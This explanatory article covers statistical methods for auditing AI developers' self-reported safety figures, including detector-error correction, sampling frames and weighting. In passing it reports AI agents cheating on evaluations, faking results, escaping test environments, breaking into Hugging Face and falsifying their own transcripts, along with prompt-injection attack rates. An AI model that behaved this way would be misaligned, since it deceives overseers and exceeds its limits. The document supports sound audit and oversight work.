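# Verifying AI developers' self-reported safety metrics with third-party audits

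## Safety metrics, self-reports and third-party audits

AI developers publish figures on how safely their systems behave, such as how often a chatbot deceives its users or how often an outsider can trick a software agent into leaking data. Most public data on this comes from the developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In a third-party audit, an organisation outside the developer makes its own judgement of the evidence. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) observes that frameworks for governing AI increasingly rely on such audits. However, an auditor can usually examine only a small part of the evidence behind a published figure.

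*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma. A company's statements draw on inside access, but the company has a stake in the answer, while outsiders who may have no stake often lack that access. The statistical task is to combine the developer's broad but possibly biased figures with the auditor's narrow, independent ones, and to state how far off the combined estimate may be. Survey statisticians, nuclear inspectors and environmental regulators faced this problem long before AI developers did.

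### What a safety metric measures

A safety metric is a number describing how safely a system behaves over a defined set of cases, such as the share of sessions with a violation. In *ASSERT*, a Microsoft method for auditing generative AI, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) ask auditors to specify four things before they interpret any rate: the behaviour, the unit (one conversation, for instance), the population of units that the figure describes, and the target quantity, such as average compliance over that population. Auditors also need a rule for deciding whether a unit is a violation, and someone or something to apply it.

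Social media platforms have published metrics of this sort for years. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports "prevalence", the estimated number of views that showed violating content divided by the estimated number of all views. Each post therefore counts once per view. If 0.1% of posts broke the rules but each drew ten times the usual audience, prevalence would be about 1%. Meta leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, and it measures fake accounts as a share of monthly active accounts instead of using views. The choice of platform can also roughly halve the figure. Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022) puts bullying and harassment at 0.08% of views on Facebook and 0.04–0.05% on Instagram.

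One current metric for AI agents, which carry out tasks by running code and using other software, is the cheating rate. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents hard assignments in ten categories and, in most of them, planted a temptation such as a file containing the answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11%, the plain average of its ten category scores, which ranged from 62% in mathematical research to 0% in creative writing and four other categories. If mathematical research counted for half of the average instead of a tenth, the same model behavior would give a score of about 34%. The score also depends on the software through which a model reads files and issues commands. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's own software with a general-purpose version, the average for the model Muse Spark 1.3 over nine categories rose from 41.6% to 96.6%.

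The security startup Gray Swan measures much the same misbehavior in a different set of models, though three models appear in both sets of results. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

| Model | CheatBench, from Phan and colleagues | Gray Swan's test, from Faisal |
|---|---|---|
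| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

The levels differ between the two columns, and the bottom two models swap ranks. Neither column is wrong, because they measure different behavior. Gray Swan's rule covers acts such as deleting a file that another team still needs, while most CheatBench categories depend on whether the agent tried to use planted reference material.

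Evaluators also have to choose whether a failed attempt to cheat counts. CheatBench counts attempts, as does the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a run on a hacking exercise is positive if the model tried a forbidden shortcut at any point. The American standards agency NIST reported only successful cheating that human reviewers had confirmed. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an earlier count by Stein, Brown and colleagues, in which 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, had succeeded by cheating. That count excludes runs in which the model cheated but still failed from both the numerator and the denominator. *Every Model Cheats* includes those runs, as well as probing of the test infrastructure.

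Attack success rates, which measure how often attackers get an AI system to break its rules, vary even more with the denominator. Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4%. Yet The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives an average success rate of 12.7% for the same competition, which must come from a different denominator or weighting. The Decoder also reports rates of 27.1% for instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page, and 5.7% for direct requests.

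Attack success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, so either figure could be reported for the same system. Gray Swan's 2026 tracker measures success within multiple attempts, and iAfrica reports that scores on it range from 2.3% for the best model to 94.3% for the worst.

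Even when the population and the written rule are fixed, the measured rate can depend on who applies the rule. Fogliato and colleagues had three AI models judge 120 conversations with GPT-5.5 for deception, using the same written criteria. The judges found 80%, 82% and 95% of the conversations compliant. Of the 36 conversations that at least one of the first two judges flagged as violations, both flagged only 10. Similar overall rates are therefore weak evidence that two judges flag the same violations.

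### Item-by-item reports and headline figures

A self-report is a developer's statement about its own system. (AISI uses the term for a model's answer when a tester asks whether it cheated.) Developers' self-reports come in two forms, one of which is far more useful to an auditor.

A headline figure gives only an overall number. Meta's *Sharing results* describes a quarterly report built from five such figures, including prevalence. An item-by-item report gives the developer's verdict on every case, in effect as a table with a row for each session and a column showing whether the developer judged it a violation. Anyone can compute the headline figure from the table, but not the reverse. An auditor with the table can judge any session afresh and compare the result with the developer's verdict, so each session examined either confirms or corrects that verdict. An auditor with only the headline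 figure can compare it with their own total, but a difference between the two doesn't show which sessions the developer got wrong.

A headline figure may be an estimate. Meta estimates prevalence from samples of views that reviewers label by hand, and publishes the result with a range, or with only an upper limit for very rare violations. Developers also choose which figure to emphasize. Facebook (2021) reported a "proactive rate" above 97% for hate speech, meaning that the company found nearly all the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. The company acknowledged that this rate excludes the hate speech it missed, and preferred prevalence for that reason. Developers have motives to choose less candidly. The next section covers the record of self-reporting in other industries.

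### Producing facts, reviewing evidence, certifying

Writers on AI policy use "audit" loosely. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it. In their terms, an assessment may involve either or both, and an audit is a systematic assessment by a qualified party that aims to give others assurance. Staufer and colleagues treat an audit more simply as a formalised evaluation of a model.

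Buck, a poster on the forum LessWrong who works at the research group Redwood, distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence, which is a more useful distinction for anyone who wants an estimate at the end. When AISI or the nonprofit METR runs its own tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, it generates new facts. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it analysed evidence that Anthropic had assembled. Some projects do both, and Buck counts METR's *Frontier Risk Report* among them. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes an older case of pure review, in which the company gave an outside advisory group confidential details of how it sampled, labelled and measured violations, and asked whether its published metrics were accurate and meaningful.

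Only an audit that produces facts gives the auditor's own verdicts on cases, which can be used to correct a developer's number. The cases that the auditor examines form the audit sample, and the complete list from which the auditor draws them is the sampling frame. Review is also useful because an auditor who studies how the developer compiles its logs might discover that a whole product is missing from the list. No sample from the list, however large, would reveal this.

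Buck suspects that, during the most dangerous period, outsiders should generate only a small subset of the facts that bear on AI risk and companies should report the rest. Buck also doubts that one organisation should do both jobs. If that division of labour holds, safety assessments will still rely partly on self-reports, however good auditors become.

A certifying body decides whether a product or an organisation meets a published standard, and the answer is usually yes or no. Under a standard that allowed violations in 0.3% of sessions, a system at 0.29% and a system at 0.02% would hold the same certificate. An audit produces an estimate or a finding, which can serve as evidence for the certification decision.

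### Random error, bias and an invented example

Two auditors who draw different random samples from the same list will get slightly different answers. The standard error is the typical size of this random error. AISI's monitoring software detected cheating attempts in 67 of 475 runs by the model GPT-5.4, or 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. For a share p in n independent cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.6 percentage points here and would halve with four times as many runs.

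A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, in this case from roughly 11% to 17%. The 95% means that if AISI repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.6%, cheated a little less often than GPT-5.4 in the same tests, but the 1.5-point gap is smaller than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

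The formula assumes independent cases, but cases often resemble one another. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Suppose an auditor runs 25 scenarios five times each. If the model does exactly the same thing on every repeat, a correlation of 1, the 125 runs hold no more information than 25. Fogliato and colleagues warn of a milder form of this problem in their own work, where the intervals may be too narrow because many test cases come from one template.

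Confidence intervals of this kind do not account for bias, the amount by which an estimate is wrong on average. AISI presents its rates as lower bounds because its software may miss some attempts. Applying the same software to more runs would not find the attempts it systematically misses.

A hypothetical example shows bias without random error. A developer logs 1,000,000 agent sessions, flags 2,000 as violations and publishes a violation rate of 0.20%. The sessions actually include 5,000 violations, a rate of 0.50%, and the developer flagged 1,600 of them.

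| Invented example | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the developer | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,400 | 994,600 | 998,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the invented example, the developer missed 3,400 violations and wrongly flagged 400 harmless sessions. These errors partly cancel, so the count is 3,000 too low and the published rate has a bias of −0.30 percentage points. The bias is not due to sampling, because the developer covered every session. If the developer logged another ten million sessions in the same way, the published rate would still be two-fifths of the true rate.

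The flags are still useful, because four in five flagged sessions are violations, compared with one in 200 of all sessions. The correlation between being flagged and being a violation is about 0.50. Ignoring the flags would discard most of what the developer knows, but accepting the developer's total without checking it would carry its bias into the audit.

In practice, the hypothetical developer's auditor would see only the last column of the table, the 2,000 flagged sessions and the 998,000 others, and would have to estimate the rest, including the true rate of violations. To estimate that rate from a random sample, the auditor would need to examine more than 200 sessions, since 200 would contain only one violation on average.

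## Why self-reported figures are biased

Developers usually want their published violation rates to be low, but even an honest developer's figures can be biased. In the invented example, the developer was honest, but errors in its flagging made the published rate 0.20% instead of 0.50%.

A faulty detector like this one is one of five common sources of bias. An auditor who judges logged sessions again from scratch can find some of these sources but not others.

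| Source of bias | What happens | Can an audit of logged cases reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable definition | The developer applies a rule that leaves out some of what readers expect it to cover | Yes, if the auditor applies a different rule; no, if the auditor adopts the developer's |
| Selective publication | The developer has several figures and publishes the flattering ones | No, unless the auditor can compute the others from the log |
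| Incomplete log | Some cases never enter the log | No |
| Faulty detector | The developer's software or reviewers miss violations or flag harmless cases | Yes |
| Deliberate misstatement | The developer knowingly changes verdicts, totals or the log itself | Changed verdicts and totals, yes; deleted cases, no |

### Definitions, selection and missing cases

A definition can be reasonable and still favour the developer. Fogliato and colleagues varied how much evidence an AI judge needed before it marked one of GPT-5.5's conversations as deceptive. About 80% of the conversations passed when any plausible evidence was enough to fail one, and more than 90% of the same conversations passed when the same judge needed unambiguous evidence. A developer could defend either standard in good faith, but would presumably prefer the second because it gives a higher pass rate.

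The choice of judge can also bias the result. Fogliato and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 each judge conversations with all three models. GPT-5.5 gave itself the highest compliance rate, 82%, against 64% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also rated itself highest, at 97%, against 80% for GPT-5.5. Grok 4.3 showed no such preference, but it passed at least 95% of every model's conversations. A developer that uses its own model as the judge may therefore get a favorable rate without intending to.

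Selective publication can bias self-reported figures even when every figure is correct. Suppose a developer runs the same unbiased test five times and publishes only the lowest violation rate. On average, that rate will be about 1.2 standard errors too low. For a test like AISI's of GPT-5.4, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, that is nearly two points.

Developers also choose which kinds of figure to release. According to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 reported safety improvements over earlier models, but no absolute attack success rates for different routes of attack. A developer that reports halving its attack success rate may have cut it from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%. Without the absolute rates, readers can't rule out a bad result, though the omission isn't evidence of one.

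Self-driving cars provide a well-documented example of incomplete logs. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, but Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that companies differ in how much crash information reaches them. A company whose cars transmit data after every bump will report crashes that a company relying on phone calls never hears about, and will therefore look less safe. California's older reports on test drives left out driving on private roads and some testing outside the state.

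Checking recorded entries won't reveal missing ones. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, requires auditors who suspect omissions to sample from a source that would include the omitted items, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales. An auditor of an AI developer might start from billing records and check that each paid session appears in the log.

If the invented developer also ran a voice product with 100,000 unlogged sessions, and 2,000 of those were violations, the true rate over all 1,100,000 sessions would be 0.64%. An auditor who judged every logged session perfectly would still get 0.50%.

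Deliberate misstatement differs from the other sources of bias because the developer knows the figure is wrong, though the data may not reveal this. If an auditor finds 3,400 unflagged violations, a weak detector may have missed them or an employee may have removed the flags. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should consider the cause of a misstatement as well as its size, because fraud ordinarily has wider implications than error.

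### The detector formula

Detector errors are easier to treat mathematically. The detector here means everything between a session and the developer's final verdict on it, which may include software, an AI judge and human reviewers. Its sensitivity is the share of violations that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless sessions that it leaves unflagged. Every flag is either a violation that the detector caught or a harmless session that it flagged by mistake, so:

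reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the invented example, the detector flags 1,600 of 5,000 violations, so its sensitivity is 32%. It wrongly flags 400 of 995,000 harmless sessions, so its specificity is 99.96%. Caught violations contribute 0.16 percentage points to the reported rate (0.5% × 0.32), and false flags contribute the other 0.04.

An auditor has the reported rate and wants the true one. Rearranging the formula gives:

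true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges. In the invented example, the numerator is 0.20% − 0.04% = 0.16% and the denominator is about 0.32. Dividing them gives 0.50%, the correct rate.

Detector errors can make a developer's reported violation rate too high as well as too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. The average score from this judge is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. The invented developer's detector gives the correct figure when the true violation rate is about 0.06%. The developer understates its violations above that rate and overstates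 them below it. It would report 0.04% even if the system had no violations.

A reported violation rate can fall because there are fewer violations or because the detector misses more of them. If the hypothetical developer halved its violations to 2,500 and kept the same detector, the reported rate would fall from 0.20% to 0.12%. It would fall by the same amount if violations stayed at 5,000 and the developer switched to a detector that caught 16% of them instead of 32%, with as many false flags as before.

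### Why the correction fails for rare violations

The inverted formula can work well for common events but is fragile for rare ones. When nearly all sessions are harmless, a tiny error in the specificity implies a large error in the number of false flags. The table below varies only the specificity that the auditor enters, with the invented developer's reported rate fixed at 0.20% and the sensitivity at 32%.

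| Specificity entered | False flags per million harmless sessions | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.63% |
| 99.96% (correct) | about 400 | 0.50% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.31% |
| 99.8% | 2,000 | 0% |
| 99.7% | 3,000 | −0.32% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity changes the estimate by about 0.3 points, more than half of the true rate. Errors in the sensitivity have less effect. If the auditor assumed a sensitivity of 40%, the estimate would be 0.40%, which is wrong but still usable.

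Measuring the specificity this precisely takes a lot of cases. Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 harmless sessions at random and counts how many the detector had flagged. The expected number is 0.4. About two times in three the auditor would find none, put the specificity at 100%, and estimate the true rate at 0.63%. One false flag would bring the estimate down to 0.31%, and two would bring it to zero. (Checking the flagged sessions directly is a far better way to count false flags, since one in five of them is false.)

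*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often AI recommenders suggest items from outside a given catalogue. The researchers used an AI judge, estimated its errors from human labels, and corrected the rates for those errors. On the Amazon catalogue, the corrected rates were between 44% and 65%. On MovieLens, a film catalogue, their estimate of the judge's specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

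Some researchers correct reported rates for classifier error and replace any negative result with zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI classifier correctly identified 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs of review comments, a specificity of 96.8%. The paper sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the reported rate is below the classifier's false positive rate of 3.2%. That may be harmless when most rates are well above the cut-off. But a safety auditor who followed the same rule with an equally good classifier and a reported rate of 0.20% would announce that there were no violations, even though the correction had failed.

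*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. This happens when the detector is only slightly more likely to flag a violation than a harmless session.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case from generated test conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With no flags, the estimated sensitivity is zero and the estimated specificity is 100%, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

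The AI judge built into the system wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But it had no category for errors in the cart or in order confirmation, and it scored 113 of the 114 notes about them under "brand voice". The automated check didn't use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An auditor who tested the judge alone would have badly overestimated the sensitivity of the whole process. Zhang and colleagues examined only one product, but the same mistake would be easy to make elsewhere.

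The correction also assumes the detector makes errors at the same rates wherever the auditor applies it. In the recommender study, the AI judge was wrong on 2.3% of labelled items for MovieLens, 7.5% for the review site Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon. The error rates an auditor measures on one of a developer's products may therefore be of little use for another.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe users rather than model violations, but they raise the same rare-event problem. At a true rate of one message in 10,000, a detector with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about ten messages for every real case. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and says it has to tolerate some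 false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its detector, so outsiders can't correct the figures for detector error.

### Published scores from more than one organisation

An outsider without access to the log can still compare a developer's figure with another party's, if another party has reported one. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs.

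Outside parties often reported the results. The developer was the only source in 15.1% of cases for agent benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. However, these figures come from a collection of public results, and no one besides the developer reports the results of its private safety tests.

Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. This is not evidence that developers inflate half of their results.

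The count includes disagreements between organisations that didn't develop the model. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so they may not have tested the same one. Mismatched names are a general problem in the collection. When Reuel and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that their software had matched benchmark names correctly only 77.4% of the time.

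Differences in set-up can also produce large gaps between honest measurements. Brundage and colleagues warn that small differences in implementation, model version or even the timing of requests can change results substantially. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models inside software that splits a task into parts and combines the answers. Safety rates on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Safeguards can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. If a developer tested the model with safeguards and an outsider tested it without them, their attack success rates could differ by a factor of about 60 without either making a mistake.

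Chance also accounts for some of the disagreement, because the 5% threshold is not adjusted for sampling error. If two organisations each tested a model on 100 questions drawn at random from a large pool, and the model's true score was 80%, their results would differ by more than five points about a third of the time.

The threshold can also miss serious bias. The hypothetical developer's published rate of 0.20% is only two-fifths of the true rate of 0.50%, but the difference is 0.3 percentage points, far below the threshold.

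Better documentation would help readers separate these explanations, but 96.5% of the results that Reuel and colleagues examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 180 pairs with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

Developers' reports often compare models tested under different set-ups. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examines a random sample of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. The developers had rerun the competing models under one set-up in only 8 of them.

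### Two disputed safety figures

In 2025 OpenAI and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published very different figures on how GPT-5 handles requests related to self-harm. Futurism reports that the CCDH found harmful content in 63 of 120 GPT-5 responses (53%). OpenAI tested more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and scored the August version of GPT-5 at 77%, so 23% of responses fell short. An October update scored 91%.

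OpenAI attributed the difference to timing, because the CCDH's study did not reflect the October update. Timing can't fully explain the difference, because the August version also did much better in OpenAI's test than GPT-5 did in the CCDH's. The tests also used different prompts and different rules for judging responses. The CCDH's prompts included a request for a fictional suicide note, which GPT-5 offered to help write, and the CCDH counted such help as harmful. OpenAI chose its own conversations and applied its own definition of desired behaviour.

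Even OpenAI's own figures vary with the test. On a separate benchmark of conversations in which users express an intention to harm themselves, OpenAI scored the August version at 87.4%. Failure rates of 13%, 23% and 53% have therefore been reported for what seems to be nearly the same model. None of these rates describes ordinary use. OpenAI states that the error rates in its tests are not representative of average traffic, and neither are results from a campaign group's 120 prompts.

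The CCDH also concluded that GPT-5 was more harmful than its predecessor GPT-4o, which produced harmful content in 52 of 120 responses (43%). This finding is weaker than its other one because the nine-point difference could easily be due to chance: if the responses are independent, its standard error is about six points.

There is a simpler explanation for a gap in the figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against attacks it already knew and published a robustness score of 0.963. That is a failure rate of 3.7%. But Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a figure of 20.8%, apparently from tests by Anthropic, a competitor.

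The higher figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. In those tests, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which did about as well as GPT-5.5, 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15. The number of attempts may therefore explain most of the gap, but the two companies probably used different attacks, and 3.1% and 3.7% could be close by coincidence.

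OpenAI's choice of scale also made a large change look small. The robustness score fell only 3.5 percentage points, from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963, but the failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

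## How to choose what the auditor checks

An auditor who can see the developer's log does not have to rely on published scores. They can judge some of the logged cases afresh and estimate the true rate from those. The estimate is only as good as the selection of cases, which depends on four steps, taken in this order:

1. The developer and the auditor fix a written definition of a violation.
2. The developer commits to its verdict on every case.
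3. The auditor obtains the sampling frame and tests whether it is complete.
4. The auditor draws cases at random, with known probabilities.

Some election officials already work this way. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires each county to keep a list of its paper ballots that is independent of the voting machines, and to check that the machines' file has one record per ballot card. The county uploads both files on the tenth day after the election, three days before members of the public roll ten-sided dice to set the random number that determines which ballots to check. Audit boards then read the chosen ballots using a published guide to voter intent, and the state compares their readings with the machines' records.

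### What goes wrong out of order

If the developer and auditor settle the definition after reading the cases, either can argue for the version that suits it. The choice of evidence standard alone can change the result, as it did with GPT-5.5's deception scores. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) recommends a written rule that covers ambiguous cases in advance. Farahat audited a language model's labels on 35,618 job advertisements, and the rule had to state whether a hybrid job counts as remote. The people reading the cases should also not see the label they are checking, because knowing the developer's verdict could sway their own.

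If a developer can still edit its verdicts after learning which sessions the auditor will check, it can hide its errors by correcting only the verdicts in that sample. In the invented example, a random sample of 2,000 sessions would contain about seven missed violations and one false flag. The developer could appear to have made no mistakes by changing about eight of its million verdicts. The main sign of the edits would be about ten flags in the sample, where the published rate implies four.

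A developer can commit to its verdicts without handing over the data by publishing a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters it. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026), the data's owner registers hashes of every item with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public source of random numbers that neither side controls determines the sample. If the owner cannot produce a selected item, the audit fails.

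An owner could exploit this scheme by registering several versions of the same list, seeing what each draw selects, and showing the auditor only the most flattering one. With ten bad items among 1,000 and a 10% sample, a single draw has a 35% chance of missing all ten. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that an owner with five draws to choose from has an 88% chance of getting at least one that misses them all. They propose that both sides agree in advance on the name of a single commitment, and that the auditor ask the servers directly what the owner registered under that name.

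If the developer draws the sample, nobody else can tell whether it was random. Letting the auditor choose cases by judgement removes that suspicion, but the auditor can't calculate a standard error from a sample chosen that way. The PCAOB standard for financial audits accepts "haphazard" selection as long as every item has an opportunity to be selected. That may be enough to support an auditor's opinion, but estimating a violation rate with a stated error requires knowing each case's chance of being selected.

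### Testing whether the list is complete

A hash shows that nobody has changed the list since the developer committed to it but, as Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show that the list was complete. Legal duties to keep logs help only partly. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and requires organisations that use them to keep the logs they control. Many companies may therefore hold records of one system, and a developer's list could have gaps even if nobody deleted anything.

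Outside investigators faced this problem in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three visits to OpenAI. The investigators made the second partly to ask how OpenAI had constructed the datasets it gave them, and the third to work with a more comprehensive set of transcripts, which still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale, but it means that an auditor of AI agents should look for records the agents could not have accessed.

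Checking billing records against the log, as described earlier, is an easy way to find large gaps. If the invented developer has the unlogged voice product and every session produces a bill, a random sample of 50 bills would include a bill for at least one of the 100,000 unlogged sessions more than 99% of the time. A sample of that size would probably miss a gap of one session in 10,000.

User complaints and incident reports are less representative than bills, but they point to sessions that went badly, the ones a developer would have most reason to leave out. If 40 complaints each identify a session and the auditor cannot find 12 of those sessions in the log, the log is incomplete. The auditor can't infer that 30% of all sessions are missing, because people who complain are not a random sample of users. Complaints also can't reveal violations that no user noticed.

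Public incident lists provide a weaker test of the log. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents misbehaved, for example by faking results or escaping from a test environment. An auditor could check whether the log contains each incident within the audit's scope. A missing incident would be a serious finding, but finding them all would prove little, since the developer knows which incidents are public.

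Once the auditor has found a gap, the best remedy is to list the missing sessions and draw from them too. If that is impossible, the honest result is a range. With 100,000 unseen voice sessions, the invented developer's true violation rate could be as low as 0.45%, if none of them were violations, or as high as 9.5%, if all of them were. (Overlaps between independent outside lists can sometimes narrow such a range.)

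Extra log entries distort the violation rate too. If the invented developer's log also contained a million harmless automated test sessions, the rate would fall from 0.50% to 0.25% even though the system treated its users no differently. The auditor should therefore trace some log entries back to real customers, as well as customers' bills into the log.

Sometimes a case is on the list but the evidence for it is missing. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether counting such items as errors would change their conclusion, and what the reason for the missing evidence implies about management's integrity. If a random sample of 2,000 sessions contains ten violations and 20 missing transcripts, the rate in the sample is between 0.5% and 1.5%. If the auditor dropped the 20 without saying so, the reported rate would be about 0.5%, and readers wouldn't know it could be as high as 1.5%.

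### Why risk-based selection misleads

Auditors often prefer to look where they expect trouble. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys audit systems in other fields and notes that public inspections tend to start from a complaint or a rule about risk, because regulators lack the capacity to inspect everyone. For AI agents, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests sampling successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent might have found a shortcut. Targeted checks like these are better than random selection if the only aim is to find and fix violations, but they are a bad way to estimate how common violations are.

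Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, give an example in which an automatic judge scores each case from 0 to 1. The scores are spread evenly over that range, and the true outcome happens to equal the score, so the true average is 0.50. The auditor always checks cases with scores above 0.5 and checks the others 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, the auditor will see 500 with an average of 0.75 and about 50 with an average of 0.25:

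audited average = (500 × 0.75 + 50 × 0.25) ÷ 550 ≈ 0.70

Starting with a million cases would give the same answer. The bias can also be downward. If the true outcome were 1 minus the score, the audited average would be about 0.30, while the true average would still be 0.50.

Biased selection can reverse a comparison between two systems. Ao and colleagues add a second system with a true average of 0.625, whose best outcomes are among the cases with low scores. Under the same rule, its audited average is about 0.32, so the first system looks more than twice as good even though it is worse.

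The auditor can repair the estimate by weighting each audited case by the inverse of its selection probability:

estimated average = (sum of outcome ÷ selection probability over the audited cases) ÷ (number of cases in the frame)

Cases with high scores are selected with probability 1, so each counts once, while cases with low scores are selected with probability 0.1, so each audited one counts ten times. The estimate becomes (500 × 0.75 + 50 × 10 × 0.25) ÷ 1,000 = 0.50, the correct value. The method works whatever the outcomes are, because a case with a 10% chance of selection appears in one audit in ten, on average, and counts ten times when it does. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

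Weighting each audited case by the inverse of its selection probability corrects the bias only if the auditor knows the probabilities and none of them is zero. *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019) describes Italian tax audits whose selection criteria were confidential, so the researchers had no probabilities to use in correcting the bias. Zero probabilities leave a gap that weighting can't fix. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the auditor never checked cases below 0.5, the audited average would be 0.75 however the cases were weighted. Very small probabilities are valid but can make the estimate unreliable. At 1%, each selected case counts a hundred times, so one or two unusual cases can swing the result.

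The American tax authority, the IRS, selects audits separately for two purposes. It chooses some returns for their risk, to collect unpaid tax, and draws a stratified random sample of about 15,000 a year to estimate how much tax people underpay. It leaves the risk-selected audits out of that estimate. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used IRS data to test whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. Choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment and estimating the total from a model produced a substantial bias, which even a little random selection greatly reduced. The paper also tested giving riskier returns a higher but known probability of selection. This removed the bias and found comparable amounts of unpaid tax, but the estimates varied more.

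*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems. An expert reviews every decision in which the system has low confidence. The expert also reviews a small random share of the rest, because the audit would otherwise miss every error made with high confidence. The method then weights each error found by the inverse of the probability that the decision was audited.

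### Stratifying by the developer's verdict

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. A case's selection probability is the number of cases drawn from its group divided by the size of the group. When the developer's report is item by item, the obvious groups are flagged and unflagged sessions, because flagged sessions are far more likely to be violations.

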